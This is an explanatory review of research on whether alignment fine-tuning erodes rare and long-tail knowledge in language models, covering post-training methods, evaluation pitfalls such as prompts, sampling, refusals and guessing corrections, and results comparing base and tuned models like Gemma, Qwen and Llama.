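# Does Alignment Fine-Tuning Erode Rare and Minority Knowledge in Language Models?

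## What happens to a model after pretraining, and what could be lost?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Developers build one in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to make these predictions from trillions of tokens of web pages, scientific papers and code, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers teach the base model to follow instructions, answer in ways people like, refuse dangerous requests and, in recent years, reason at length before answering. This produces a tuned model, the kind that ChatGPT and its competitors all run on.

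Alignment fine-tuning is the part of post-training that fits a model's behaviour to human preferences and safety rules. Since 2022 researchers have disagreed about how it affects the model's knowledge. Some think it changes only how the model answers and leaves its knowledge intact. Others think the model loses some of what it learned in pretraining, most likely things that were rare in the training text, such as obscure facts, dialects, the customs of small communities, and opinions that few people hold.

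### From base model to assistant

A base model continues text. Given a question, it may answer, but it may instead repeat the question, add more questions or supply background, as Lin, Ravichander and colleagues observed in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023). All of these are plausible continuations, since a question on a web page often appears in a list of questions.

OpenAI's first widely used tuned model, InstructGPT, shows the difference. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, printed its answers beside those of GPT-3, the base model it came from. One prompt asked, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more writing assignments of the same sort, none of them about a frog. InstructGPT wrote the story. (The researchers picked the prompts to make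 a point, but did not pick among the outputs.)

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People, or now often another model, write example answers to a set of prompts. The model being trained learns to reproduce those answers by predicting the next token, as in pretraining, but from far less text. InstructGPT's SFT set had about 13,000 prompts.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) came next for InstructGPT. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learned to predict their rankings. The tuned model then generated answers, and training pushed it towards those with a higher predicted score. A KL penalty reduced the reward as the model's token probabilities moved away from those of the SFT model, which kept it from producing odd text that scored well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same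 goal without a separate reward model. It uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and trains the model directly to favour the preferred one. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a program often supplies the reward, for example by checking a sum or running tests on a piece of code.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a recent pipeline from end to end. The model, an open one from the Allen Institute for AI, goes through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The 32-billion-parameter version took about 47 days of pretraining and nine of post-training, including repeated trial runs. InstructGPT's tuning was lighter, though by a different measure. It used under 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). Late in Olmo 3's base training, the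 team added instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for post-training, so a present-day base model is not trained purely on found text.

### Rare knowledge and how to measure it

A few facts appear constantly in web text, but most appear rarely, and these rare ones are called long-tail knowledge. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) reviewed the research for their survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, and found no agreed definition. They divide long-tail knowledge into linguistic (small languages, dialects), cultural, specialist (rare diseases, local statutes) and temporal (very recent events, history that few people have digitised).

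The standard benchmark for knowledge of rare facts is PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions introduced in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022). The researchers drew statements at random from Wikidata, a structured database linked to Wikipedia. Each statement connects a subject to an object through one of 16 relations, such as a film to its director, and the researchers used a fixed template to turn it into a question. They measured popularity by the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article, as a proxy for how often the web discusses the subject. Counting mentions in the training text would have taken a lot of computation, and would have been impossible for models whose training data is secret.

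Accuracy rose with the subject's popularity for almost every relation, and larger models did better mostly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 6 billion parameters got 15% right, one with 20 billion got 16%, and a version of the much larger GPT-3 got 19%. Even those scores slightly overstate what the models know, because some answers can be guessed. A person's name often suggests a country, and "red" is a reasonable guess for a colour.

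Badhe and colleagues give four reasons why models learn rare facts poorly. The expected training signal for a fact is proportional to how often the fact appears. Between appearances, many updates from more common material alter the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that store what the model has learned). A generic guess often lowers the prediction error more than the correct but unlikely name would. Finally, the software that divides text into tokens splits unusual names into many fragments, which makes them harder to learn as units.

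All of that happens in pretraining. The smaller models tested on PopQA were base models, while the GPT-3 version had already been through RLHF, and both kinds did worse on obscure subjects. A low score on rare facts is therefore not, by itself, evidence that tuning removed anything.

The 2022 numbers also still roughly fit some recent open models, but not the strongest models. Ettinger and colleagues reported PopQA scores of roughly 27% to 37% for ten recent open models, barely better than GPT-3's. But on the 1,094 long-tail questions of *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), the three best models gave at least one verified answer more than 97% of the time. Their most common fault was giving only some of the accounts when sources documented several.

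### Four things a model could lose

Rare facts are the simplest case. A question has a right answer, and a loss shows up as a lower share of right answers.

A dialect has no set of correct answers to score a model against. Comprehension and production also need separate tests, because neither implies the other. A model may understand African American Vernacular English well, for example, and never write it. A benchmark of factual questions in standard English measures neither ability.

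Knowledge of small traditions includes both facts, such as when a festival falls and who may attend, and framing. Badhe and colleagues cite findings that models merge distinct indigenous histories or read Western norms into them. Such a model could get every date right and still describe a tradition as a local variant of a larger one.

For minority viewpoints, the relevant measures are how often a model expresses a view when the prompt leaves the choice open and how faithfully it does so on request, rather than accuracy. If a fifth of a population holds an opinion and a model gives the majority's opinion in all of 100 answers, the minority's opinion is missing even though no single answer is wrong. One reason to expect tuning to affect which views a model expresses is that the reward comes from particular people's preferences. For InstructGPT, those people were about 40 contractors, mostly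 English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and most comparisons had only one rater. OpenAI described the model as biased towards the cultural values of English-speaking people.

### Stored, reachable and offered

Saying that a model "no longer knows" something can mean that the knowledge is no longer stored, reachable, or offered by default. Knowledge is *stored* if it is in the weights, so that some procedure can elicit it without teaching it to the model again. It is *reachable* if the model produces it when a user asks for it, and *offered by default* if the model produces it when the user hasn't specifically asked for it. For example, a request for "a wedding speech" tests what the model offers by default, while a request for a speech suited to a Hmong wedding tests whether knowledge of Hmong weddings is reachable.

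Some of a model's abilities are easier to elicit than others. Another prompt that Ouyang and colleagues printed asked what a certain list does in a short computer program. GPT-3's printed reply was a set of multiple-choice options, as if the question came from an exam, but it answered the question in about half of repeated samples. InstructGPT's printed reply was a direct explanation, though not quite correct, and the researchers found InstructGPT more reliable than GPT-3 on questions about code in general. Tuning had turned a kind of answer that GPT-3 already gave some of the time into the default. The worry about rare knowledge is that tuning may also make some answers less likely to appear.

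*Suppression* means that the weights still hold the knowledge but ordinary prompts no longer bring it out. *Deletion* means that the weights no longer hold it, so the model would have to be taught it again. *Default collapse*, which is milder than both, means that a view no longer appears by default but the model still expresses it faithfully on request. A single convincing success at eliciting a fact shows that it is stored, but any number of failures only makes deletion more likely, because a better prompt might have worked.

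Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested this distinction using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. They count a fact as encoded if the model usually reproduces it when given the passage that leads up to it in the original article. They count it as known only if the model usually answers four separate questions about it, two in each direction (which band first played at this club, and where this band first played). The best models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but, without step-by-step reasoning, failed to recall 25% to 33% of them. Encoding rates for popular and rare facts differed by only a few percentage points, while recall rates often differed by more than 25. Many rare facts that a 2022-style quiz would count as absent may therefore be stored in the weights, at least in the largest models. The study does not test whether tuning made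 them harder to recall, because the 13 models include no base model paired with its tuned version.

Tuning can change how a model uses information it holds, for better or worse. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal states of six base models and their tuned versions. In every model, the classifiers could tell true negated statements from false ones almost perfectly. Several base models still answered questions about such statements poorly, and post-training corrected their answers. When the task was to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text, post-training made the answers worse on average, although the two kinds of text could still be told apart from the internal states. Both tasks concern text in the prompt rather than facts from memory, so these results don't show that tuning also changes how a model uses the rare facts it knows.

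### The dispute since 2022

In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF lowered scores on two reading-comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), a sentence-completion test (HellaSwag) and French-to-English translation. They called this loss of ability in exchange for better behaviour an "alignment tax". Mixing some of the original pretraining text into the RLHF stage reduced the losses on every test and turned the one on HellaSwag into a gain, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on the others. A stronger KL penalty worked less well. Because the reading tests supply the passage that contains the answer, they measure a skill and provide little evidence about facts in memory, although the finding is often cited as evidence of forgetting.

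A year later, *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) made the opposite claim. The researchers trained a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no RLHF. Human judges rated its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. The researchers argued from this that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that alignment teaches it which format to use with users, a view they called the superficial alignment hypothesis. Lin and colleagues then had a tuned model write answers and checked how the base model ranked each token. The tuned model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The exceptions were mostly words such as "However" and "Thank". With three worked examples and some general instructions in the prompt, strong base models matched or beat their tuned counterparts.

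This is good evidence that tuned models draw on what pretraining gave them, but much weaker evidence that nothing gets lost. The token comparison uses only the tuned model's answers, so it misses anything the base model would have mentioned but the tuned model leaves out. Averaging over all tokens also hides errors about rare facts, because one wrong surname makes an answer wrong but barely changes the percentage. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects more generally that such studies give the hypothesis some support but don't establish how far it holds.

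Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, attribute much of the dispute to undefined terms such as "knowledge". They instead measure the length of the shortest program that, with access to a model's weights, reaches a given score on a task. Getting the best performance from a base model could take a program of megabytes or even gigabytes, but a far shorter one was enough after post-training. On this account, post-training mainly makes what the model has already learned easier to access. However, the tasks were mathematics, translation and instruction following, which developers tune for, and the definition allows for access to other material getting worse. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, report such a case, in which base models recalled facts better than their tuned versions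 by a margin that varied greatly between model families.

Such variation is hard to trace to a cause because most studies compare a released base model with the released tuned version, which are separated by a whole training pipeline. Even when developers publish the intermediate stages, as they did for only two of Laubrock's six model families, each stage changes both the data and the method. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the SFT stage of one Olmo 3 model starts from the SFT version of the corresponding reasoning model and adds about 2.2 million examples, including function calls. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) cautions that contrasts between public checkpoints "do not isolate the effect of an individual training objective".

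Stages can also have opposing effects. The PopQA score of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model was 33.1% after SFT, rose to 37.0% after DPO and fell to 31.9% after reinforcement learning. Scores on this test typically vary by less than 0.2 points between runs. Comparing only the models at the start and end of such a pipeline would show the net change, but not whether preference training, coding examples or rewards for correct math answers had caused it.

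## How can a base model and its tuned version be compared fairly?

Suppose a researcher gives a base model and its tuned version the prompt "What is the area of Lake Vygozero?" The tuned model replies with a figure, while the base model may continue with a question about the lake's depth. Scoring these replies would favor the tuned model, even though both models may have learned the fact. A base model usually needs examples in the prompt to show what kind of text comes next. Developers train tuned models on conversations in a fixed template, with special markers showing whose turn it is.

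Researchers often give each model the kind of prompt that suits it. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026), for instance, gave tuned models a direct question and base models a statement to complete. But the two models then differ in both weights and prompt, so if the tuned model scores lower, either could be the cause.

### Separating the weights from the interface

Khalil and Mourad separate the effect of the weights from that of the interface by adding a third condition. They query the base model with text to complete, the tuned model through its chat template, and the tuned model again with the same text as the base model. A gap between the two models on this shared completion prompt suggests that the weights are responsible, whereas the interface is the likely cause if the tuned model scores differently on its two prompts. In their final system, the completion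 prompt for a lake gives the areas of several other places in sentences with the same pattern, then breaks off partway through the sentence about the lake.

The completion prompt suits the base model, so the tuned model may do badly on it simply because post-training has moved it away from such text. If the tuned model also trails the base model with the chat prompt, an awkward prompt is a less likely explanation, though a better chat prompt might still exist. Wording also matters, so Khalil and Mourad tried several phrasings per fact ("The area of X is", "X covers an area of") and reported each model's best. They chose the best phrasing using the same 100 questions they scored, which makes the scores slightly too high, especially for a model whose results vary a lot between phrasings.

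In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) used the same three conditions to study how varied a model's stories are. Their base models often drifted into repetition or text that was not a story, so every prompt included the first 20 tokens of a human-written story. Tuned models wrote less varied stories even with the completion prompt, and the chat template usually reduced variety further, so both the weights and the interface contributed. *The Price of Format* (2025) tests the interface in more detail by comparing the full template, a version with meaningless placeholders instead of the special markers, a version with plain "user" and "assistant" labels, and a bare instruction.

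Researchers disagree about giving examples to base models. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave none, because examples might change how a model reasons. Their base models received the same prompts as the versions trained with reinforcement learning, and often produced badly formatted or nonsensical replies. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, gave base models a few examples solely to teach the answer format. For rare facts, including examples seems less risky than leaving them out, since a model can't work out one lake's area from the areas of others. Examples can still bias guesses towards a certain range, so Khalil and Mourad took one numerical example from each fifth of the range of known values.

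### The most frequent answer and the sampling ceiling

A model's answer to a question depends partly on chance, because the software usually picks each token at random in proportion to its probability. Khalil and Mourad therefore sampled 8 to 12 answers per question and calculated two scores. The first is the share of questions whose most frequent answer is right. The second, the sampling ceiling, is the share for which the right answer appears at least once, which is the highest score any method of choosing among the samples could reach.

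An invented example with four questions and ten samples per question shows how the scores can differ. In it, all wrong answers to the same question are identical.

| Question | Right answers from the base model | Right answers from the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| B | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| C | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| D | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The base model's most frequent answer is right on A, B and C, which gives 75%. The tuned model's most frequent answer is right only on A, which gives 25%. Yet both have a ceiling of 75%, because the tuned model still occasionally produces the right answers to B and C. If those answers had never appeared in its samples, its ceiling would have fallen to 25% and the evidence for a deeper loss would be stronger.

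*The Benchmark Illusion* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for pruning, which removes some of a model's weights to reduce the compute it needs. The accuracy of the model's top answer fell from 46.9% to 37.8%, while the ceiling over ten samples fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. Reinforcement learning can raise the first score. One base model that Yue and colleagues tested solved 34.5% of a set of math problems on a single try, and 74.4% after such training. With 256 tries per problem, it solved 96.2% before the training and 97.2% after.

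A ceiling means little without the number of samples behind it. An answer with a 2% chance of appearing in any one sample has an 18% chance of turning up in ten samples and a 99% chance in 256. Both models therefore need the same number, and absence from ten samples is weak evidence that the knowledge has gone. To get a steadier estimate, Yue and colleagues draw more samples than they need. If *c* of *n* samples are right, the chance that a random selection of *m* of them contains at least one right answer is

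1 − C(*n* − *c*, *m*) / C(*n*, *m*),

where C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* items from *n*. With ten samples, two of them right, and selections of five, this gives 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

More samples also produce more lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues checked for these by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model could solve in a school-math test. The base model had at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the version trained with reinforcement learning for 23 of 25. This check doesn't work for bare facts, which come with no reasoning to inspect. If a question has only a few plausible answers, such as which country a person comes from, the model whose answers vary more, likely the base model, will guess correctly more often by luck. Questions about exact figures or unusual names are harder to get right by luck.

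### One temperature for two models

Temperature controls how far sampling strays from the most probable tokens. Post-training often concentrates probability on fewer continuations, so at the same temperature a tuned model may repeat itself more than its base model and make fewer distinct attempts at the answer. Yue and colleagues measured the entropy, or spread, of the output probabilities on one set of competition problems. At a temperature of 0.6, the model trained with reinforcement learning had an entropy of 0.22. They had to raise its temperature to 0.9 to reach 0.47, about the same as the base model's entropy at a temperature of 0.6.

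The choice of sampling temperature can change the result of a comparison. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), one model's ceiling over 256 samples was 58.25% at a temperature of 0.4, 61.40% at 0.6 and 59.10% at 0.8. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025), a base model never caught up with its version trained by reinforcement learning when given more samples at one temperature, but it did when samples from several temperatures were pooled. A gap of two or three points between ceilings at a single temperature is therefore hard to interpret.

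These results are about math, and a model's usual answer to a factual question seems much less sensitive to temperature. *Blind Men and the Elephant* compared temperatures of 0 and 1 on its long-tail questions, and the share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point for each of four models. Khalil and Mourad found only noise between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.3 in a system that kept recurring answers. Neither check measured the ceiling, where rare answers count and temperature should matter more. Testing each model at several temperatures, or matching the spread of their outputs, would address the problem.

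### Why averages hide loss

Comparing two accuracy scores can miss a loss of knowledge, even when the prompts and temperatures match. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly both before and after tuning. It may have kept the same 60, or it may have lost 15 facts about local history and gained 15 answers in algebra. Harmon and colleagues point out that remembering one American president does not make up for forgetting another.

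A fair comparison follows each question separately. *Forgetting* is the share of all questions that the base model gets right and the tuned version gets wrong, and *backward transfer* is the share that go from wrong to right. The fall in accuracy equals forgetting minus backward transfer, so a fall of 10 points could mean 10 points of forgetting and no gains, or 25 points of forgetting and 15 of gains. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) observed similar turnover during reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose and then levelled off after about 100 steps, but the number of problems that the model had once solved and now got wrong kept rising.

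Some flips are due only to random sampling. If a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, it will go from right to wrong across two independent runs 24% of the time, even though the model hasn't changed. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* uses several samples per question, so that a fall from 16 correct out of 16 to 12 counts as a partial loss. Running the base model twice and counting the flips between runs would also give a baseline for how many flips happen by chance.

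### Correcting for lucky guesses

Multiple-choice tests also produce flips by chance, because a model may guess correctly before tuning and wrongly afterwards. Harmon and colleagues estimate how many such flips to expect. They assume that a model either knows the answer or picks at random among the *k* options, and that its guesses before and after tuning are independent.

Let *a* be the model's accuracy. Its wrong answers, a share of 1 − *a*, are then all failed guesses. A random guess fails *k* − 1 times for every time it succeeds, so the share of lucky guesses is

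(1 − *a*) / (*k* − 1).

A false case of forgetting needs a lucky guess before tuning and a wrong answer after it. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the expected share:

chance forgetting = [(1 − *a* before) / (*k* − 1)] × (1 − *a* after).

Corrected forgetting is the observed share minus this amount, or zero if the result is negative. The same correction applies to backward transfer, for the same reason.

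If accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70% and no question goes from wrong to right, observed forgetting is 10 points. Before tuning, 20% of answers were wrong, which implies that lucky guesses made up 20/3, or about 6.7%, of all answers. After tuning, 30% of answers were wrong, so chance would account for 30% of that 6.7%, or 2 points of the observed forgetting. Corrected forgetting is therefore 8 points. Harmon and colleagues give "about 6%" for an example with these accuracies, but their formula yields 8%. By the same assumptions, the model knew about 73.3% of the answers before tuning (80 − 6.7), so it lost about 11% of what it knew.

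The figure is an estimate and may be too high or too low. The formula applies the average error rate of 30% to the questions that the model had guessed, but a model that had to guess before tuning will probably have to guess again. If it guessed again on all of them, three quarters of its answers would be wrong, and chance would explain 5 points instead of 2. A model may also forget an answer and then guess it correctly, which hides a real loss. Models rarely guess evenly, since they can often rule out an implausible option. As Harmon and colleagues note, even the forgetting measured after the correction may reflect a failure to elicit knowledge that the model still has.

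### Refusals and misread answers

Post-training teaches many models to decline questions they are unsure of. A base model given the text "The total area of Vygozero is" will nearly always supply a number. If a test counts refusals as errors, the tuned model can therefore appear to have lost facts that it would state if required to answer. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, counts refusals as errors so that no model can raise its score by skipping hard items. This is sensible for an exam, but it can overstate how much a model has forgotten.

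Refusals can be frequent, and they vary between models. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.80% of the subjects correctly, but Llama was wrong on 30.00% and declined about 31%, while Gemma was wrong on 58.67% and declined under 3%. Refusals may also be more common for some kinds of rare subject than for others. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked GPT-5.4 for everything it knew about 100 people, and it returned an empty list for 32 of them, at least twice as many as in any other category. They suspect deliberate abstention, possibly caused by safety training, because the statements it did make about people were mostly accurate.

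In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) score answers as correct, incorrect or refused, then put the refused questions to the model again with instructions that require an answer. Both results are useful for a comparison with a base model, because the first shows what an ordinary user would get and the second comes closer to what the model can recall.

A scoring program can also miss a correct answer in an unexpected format. Harmon and colleagues found that some models trained on code gave a number instead of the required option letter, or put their answer inside a Python program. The amount of forgetting they measured for these models depended heavily on how they extracted the answers.

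### Questions that miss rare knowledge

A multiple-choice question tests whether a model can recognise an answer, which is easier than recalling it. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, asked GPT-4o who wrote each of 9,108 academic papers. For papers with at most two citations, it almost never named the authors without being given options. When choosing between the real authors and three other teams from the same field, it scored 79% after a correction for guessing. Its score fell but stayed well above chance when the wrong options included a collaborator of the first author, so some of the 79% came from easy alternatives.

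A multiple-choice test can miss a loss of recall. Wen and colleagues looked at questions that a model had answered correctly in both open and multiple-choice formats before pruning. After pruning, the model could still pick the right answer from a list but could no longer produce it for 39% of these questions in Swahili, compared with 12% in English. A study of rare facts needs open questions, with multiple choice as a second test of whether some trace of the answer remains.

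A test's subject matter can also hide losses. MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Exams mostly cover facts that many textbooks repeat, so a stable score is little evidence that a model still knows about village festivals or minor film directors. A broad test can also miss changes in other abilities. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that after further training on legal data, an already tuned model gained 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, while its multilingual robustness fell by 16.4%. The paper's test suite includes PopQA but groups it with MMLU-Pro and tests of math and coding, so the group's average could hide a loss of rare facts.

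A fixed list of questions covers only what its designers thought to ask. Giordano and Razniewski instead ask a model for all the facts it can give about a subject and check them against Wikipedia and other web pages. This can reveal knowledge that no benchmark covers, but the result also depends on how much of its knowledge the model outputs. With the same weights, Claude Opus 4.6 returned nothing for 90 of 500 subjects at its lowest reasoning setting and for 15 at its highest.

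## Do tuned models recall fewer rare facts?

Some tuned models recall far fewer hard facts than their base models, while others recall about as many. For example, when asked for the areas of places, the tuned version of Google's Gemma 3 27B gives a third fewer correct answers than its base model. The tuned version of Gemma 2 27B, the previous generation's model of the same size, gives only a ninth fewer than its own base model.

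### Four pairs of models

Khalil and Mourad made this comparison while preparing an entry for LM-KBC 2026, a contest in which language models fill in a database from memory. Entrants could use open models of up to 32 billion parameters, but could not use search or fine-tuning. Each question combines a subject with one of six relations, and the model has to list every correct answer. Two relations have numeric answers, the area of a place and the seating capacity of a venue, and an answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the true value. The other four cover the countries that border a country, the exchanges that list a company's shares, the city where a person died and the winners of an award. Nearly 20% of the questions have no correct answer, for instance because the person is still alive, and a model scores on those only by giving no answer.

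To choose a model, the researchers first asked four base models and their tuned versions for 100 areas. They later ran their finished contest system on all eight models to see how much using the tuned weights, with nothing else changed, would reduce performance.

| Model | Base model, completion prompt | Tuned model, chat prompt | Tuned model, completion prompt | Sampling ceiling, base (completion) to tuned (chat) | Contest score lost with tuned weights |
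|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88% | 59% | 58% | 95% to 69% | 0.085 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72% | 37% | 32% | 84% to 47% | 0.085 |
| Mistral Nemo | 71% | 63% | 66% | 90% to 87% | 0.016 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 64% | 64% | 82% to 77% | 0.000 |

The tuned Gemma 3 27B did no better with the base model's prompt than in chat, so the chat template can't explain the drop. The loss is also large compared with the effect of model size, since the tuned 27-billion-parameter model recalled fewer areas than the 12-billion-parameter base model. A base model's score also doesn't predict how well its tuned version will do. The base versions of Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 2 27B both scored 72%, but their tuned versions scored 37% and 64%.

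The 8-point gaps for Mistral Nemo and Gemma 2 could be due to chance, since the test had 100 questions. But the researchers ran the same test on seating capacities, and no tuned model beat its base model in any of the eight comparisons.

The ceilings separate the two groups more clearly. For many places, the Gemma 3 models no longer gave the correct area in any of 8 to 12 samples. The other two models nearly always still gave it at least once, but it was less often their most frequent answer. Khalil and Mourad conclude that the tuned Gemma 3 27B "forgot facts it learned", but 8 to 12 samples are too few to show whether a fact is gone or has only become very unlikely to come up.

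The full system draws 64 to 256 samples per question and keeps the answers that recur. It scored 0.684 out of 1 with the base version of Gemma 3 27B and 0.085 lower with the tuned version, a drop of about an eighth. For Gemma 2, using the tuned weights did not lower the score. The gap on areas may have been chance, or the extra samples or small gains on other relations may have made up for it.

### Areas and borders

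The size of the gap also depends on the kind of fact. Khalil and Mourad compared their final system with the best chat system they could build around the tuned Gemma 3 27B. The chat system included worked examples, varied hints on how to approach each question and a separate yes-or-no check of every candidate answer.

| Relation | Tuned model, chat system | Base model, completion system | Difference |
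|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.617 | 0.820 | 0.203 |
| Seating capacity | 0.160 | 0.316 | 0.156 |
| City of death | 0.480 | 0.570 | 0.090 |
| Stock exchange | 0.784 | 0.872 | 0.088 |
| Award winners | 0.271 | 0.338 | 0.067 |
| Bordering countries | 0.946 | 0.958 | 0.012 |
| All questions | 0.568 | 0.684 | 0.116 |

These differences combine the effects of the weights, the prompts and the rest of the system. The tuned weights alone account for a drop of 0.085, roughly three quarters of the overall gap.

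The table is weak evidence that tuning spares facts found on thousands of web pages, such as France's border with Spain, and damages facts found on few, such as the area of Lake Vygozero. The tuned model scored 0.946 on borders, so the base model could have beaten it by 0.054 at most. With 67 questions on borders, a difference of 0.012 is less than one question.

Questions about areas also require a more exact memory than questions about borders. A model that remembers an area slightly wrong gets no credit, but a rough memory of the map is often enough to name a country's neighbours. Tuning that made all of a model's memories equally less exact would therefore lower scores more on areas, even if rarity made no difference. The results on cities of death and stock exchanges are harder still to interpret, because they depend partly on how readily a model gives no answer. The award results come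 from only ten questions.

Khalil and Mourad say that four pairs are too few to show how widespread the loss is, and that the size of the loss depends on how the developer tuned the model. They don't identify what changed between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. All four pairs are open models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the much larger models that most people use.

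### A wider range of models and subjects

Harmon and colleagues tested far more models, but on easier knowledge. They compared nearly 30 models with the versions each started from, using 12 public multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives their results for three base models that were tuned to follow instructions. "Lost" means forgetting and "gained" means backward transfer, both in percentage points and corrected for guessing.

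| Category | Qwen2.5 3B: lost | gained | Qwen2.5 32B: lost | gained | Llama 3.1 8B: lost | gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 11.7 | 7.9 | 15.2 | 3.0 | 25.3 | 3.9 |
| Knowledge | 6.8 | 13.3 | 15.3 | 7.7 | 20.6 | 10.8 |
| Language | 8.7 | 7.7 | 8.6 | 8.3 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| Liberal arts | 8.7 | 7.2 | 5.3 | 4.6 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| Logic | 10.9 | 10.2 | 4.6 | 9.0 | 10.9 | 17.0 |
| Math | 7.7 | 18.9 | 4.5 | 15.9 | 7.3 | 19.3 |
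| Science and technology | 6.5 | 11.4 | 4.4 | 9.5 | 5.9 | 15.1 |
| Common sense | 7.0 | 10.8 | 3.7 | 7.5 | 6.9 | 11.2 |
| All | 8.5 | 10.5 | 6.7 | 8.2 | 10.8 | 11.4 |

Overall, each model gained slightly more than it lost, with the largest gains in math. The researchers call the forgetting low to moderate and report that it shrinks as models grow. Across the four sizes of Qwen2.5 they tested, total forgetting fell from 8.5 points in the smallest model to 8.2, 8.0 and then 6.7 in the largest. But it did not shrink with size in the two categories with the most forgetting. In the same order, the losses were 11.7, 16.5, 14.0 and 15.2 points in culture and 6.8, 15.0, 23.4 and 15.3 in knowledge.

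Given the questions asked, these peaks are not strong evidence that tuning erodes cultural and factual knowledge. The culture category's two tasks are judging whether an invented sentence about sports is plausible and finding a film similar to several others. The knowledge category includes some questions on world facts, but also counting objects in a list and answering questions about short stories supplied in the prompt. Neither category measures knowledge of small cultures or obscure people.

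The prompts may also have exaggerated the peaks. For the two culture tasks, the base models received examples with worked reasoning, and the tuned models received none. Those examples could, for instance, have taught the base models what counts as plausible in the sports task. On MMLU, which supplies most of the math category, the prompts favored the tuned models, which reasoned step by step while the base models answered without reasoning first, so some of the gain in math probably comes from the extra reasoning. Harmon and colleagues did not run the tuned models on the base models' prompts, so their results can't separate the effects of the weights from those of the interface, whereas Khalil and Mourad's can.

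The liberal arts category is closer to the facts at issue here. All of it comes from MMLU subjects, such as world religions, prehistory and geography. Qwen2.5 32B lost 5.3 points there and gained 4.6, so its average barely moved even though about one answer in ten changed. A tuned model with an unchanged MMLU score may therefore still have lost some knowledge, even of textbook facts.

Harmon and colleagues review earlier studies of fine-tuning that disagree even on MMLU, with one reporting a loss of about 2% and another about 10%. They attribute the heavier forgetting in much of that literature to experimental setups that differ from how developers now train models.

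### Which stage does the damage?

Training a base model to reason caused losses similar to those from instruction tuning, but larger gains. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model trained from the Qwen2.5 32B base model, lost 5.4 points and gained 10.3 overall, with a gain of 22.5 in math. Its losses in culture and knowledge were again high, at 15.7 and 13.2 points. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct lost 21.4 points, but mainly because it didn't follow the prompt and sometimes produced random text in several languages.

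Harmon and colleagues also studied further reasoning training on models that developers had already tuned. Models lost 2.6 to 7.7 points when this training used little data and 1.3 to 28.8 points when it used a lot, where no single factor explained the differences. Training on a narrow range of material tended to do more harm than training on a broad mix, although answers in the wrong format inflated the losses of some code models.

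The smallest of these losses, 1.3 points, was in INTELLECT-2, which the researchers think hardly differs from the model it started from. If so, random sampling alone produces only about a point of apparent forgetting in a model of that size. The 6.7 points that Qwen2.5 32B lost in instruction tuning are therefore probably more than noise, though a base model's answers may vary more from one run to the next.

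The best direct comparison of training methods comes from Thede and colleagues. They took seven tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and trained them further on a mixture of general and legal or medical material, using SFT, DPO, or both in turn. SFT caused much more drift than DPO. In a comparison that matched the amount of data, the mix of subjects and the learning rate, scores fell on average by 12.7% after SFT and 2.7% after DPO, relative to each model's original score.

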